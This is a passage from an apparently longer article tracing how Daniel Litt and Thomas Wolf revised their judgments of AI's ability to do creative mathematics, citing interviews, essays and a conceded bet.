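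Standards written beforehand avoid the problem. In 2025 Thomas Wolf, a co-founder of the AI company Hugging Face, called AI an excellent student that could not yet ask new questions or build new frameworks. After reading about the tensor paper, he said it might be the first serious counterexample to this view.

Litt's views changed more gradually, and in public. In the Epoch AI interview, he compared the open problems that AI had solved to easy or medium olympiad questions and said that models "have not really succeeded in solving problems where creativity is required". He also warned that judging a problem's difficulty after seeing a proof tempts people to move the goalposts. First Proof's February round then exceeded his expectations, and he wrote the essay "Mathematics in the Library of Babel", which uses an imaginary library to describe an optimistic future for the field. He told Scientific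 American, in *As AI keeps improving, mathematicians struggle to foretell their own future*, that he expected to do his best work in five years' time, with AI tools.

According to Be Giant's *Why this prof bet against AI’s math skills*, Daniel Litt had conceded a bet by August over whether AI could write a paper worthy of a top journal. The bet grew out of a discussion in March 2025. In September he told Lisha Li of the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz that models could combine known techniques but struggled with intuition, theory-building and finding the right questions (Li and Litt, 2026, *Daniel Litt*).

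Twelve days later, Litt (2026) qualified his view in *A beginning for mathematics*, writing that AI systems "arguably" do worse than people at theory-building, asking questions and exposition. He advised universities not to reorganise themselves around those skills, because models improve faster than institutions adapt. The tensor paper appeared ten weeks later.
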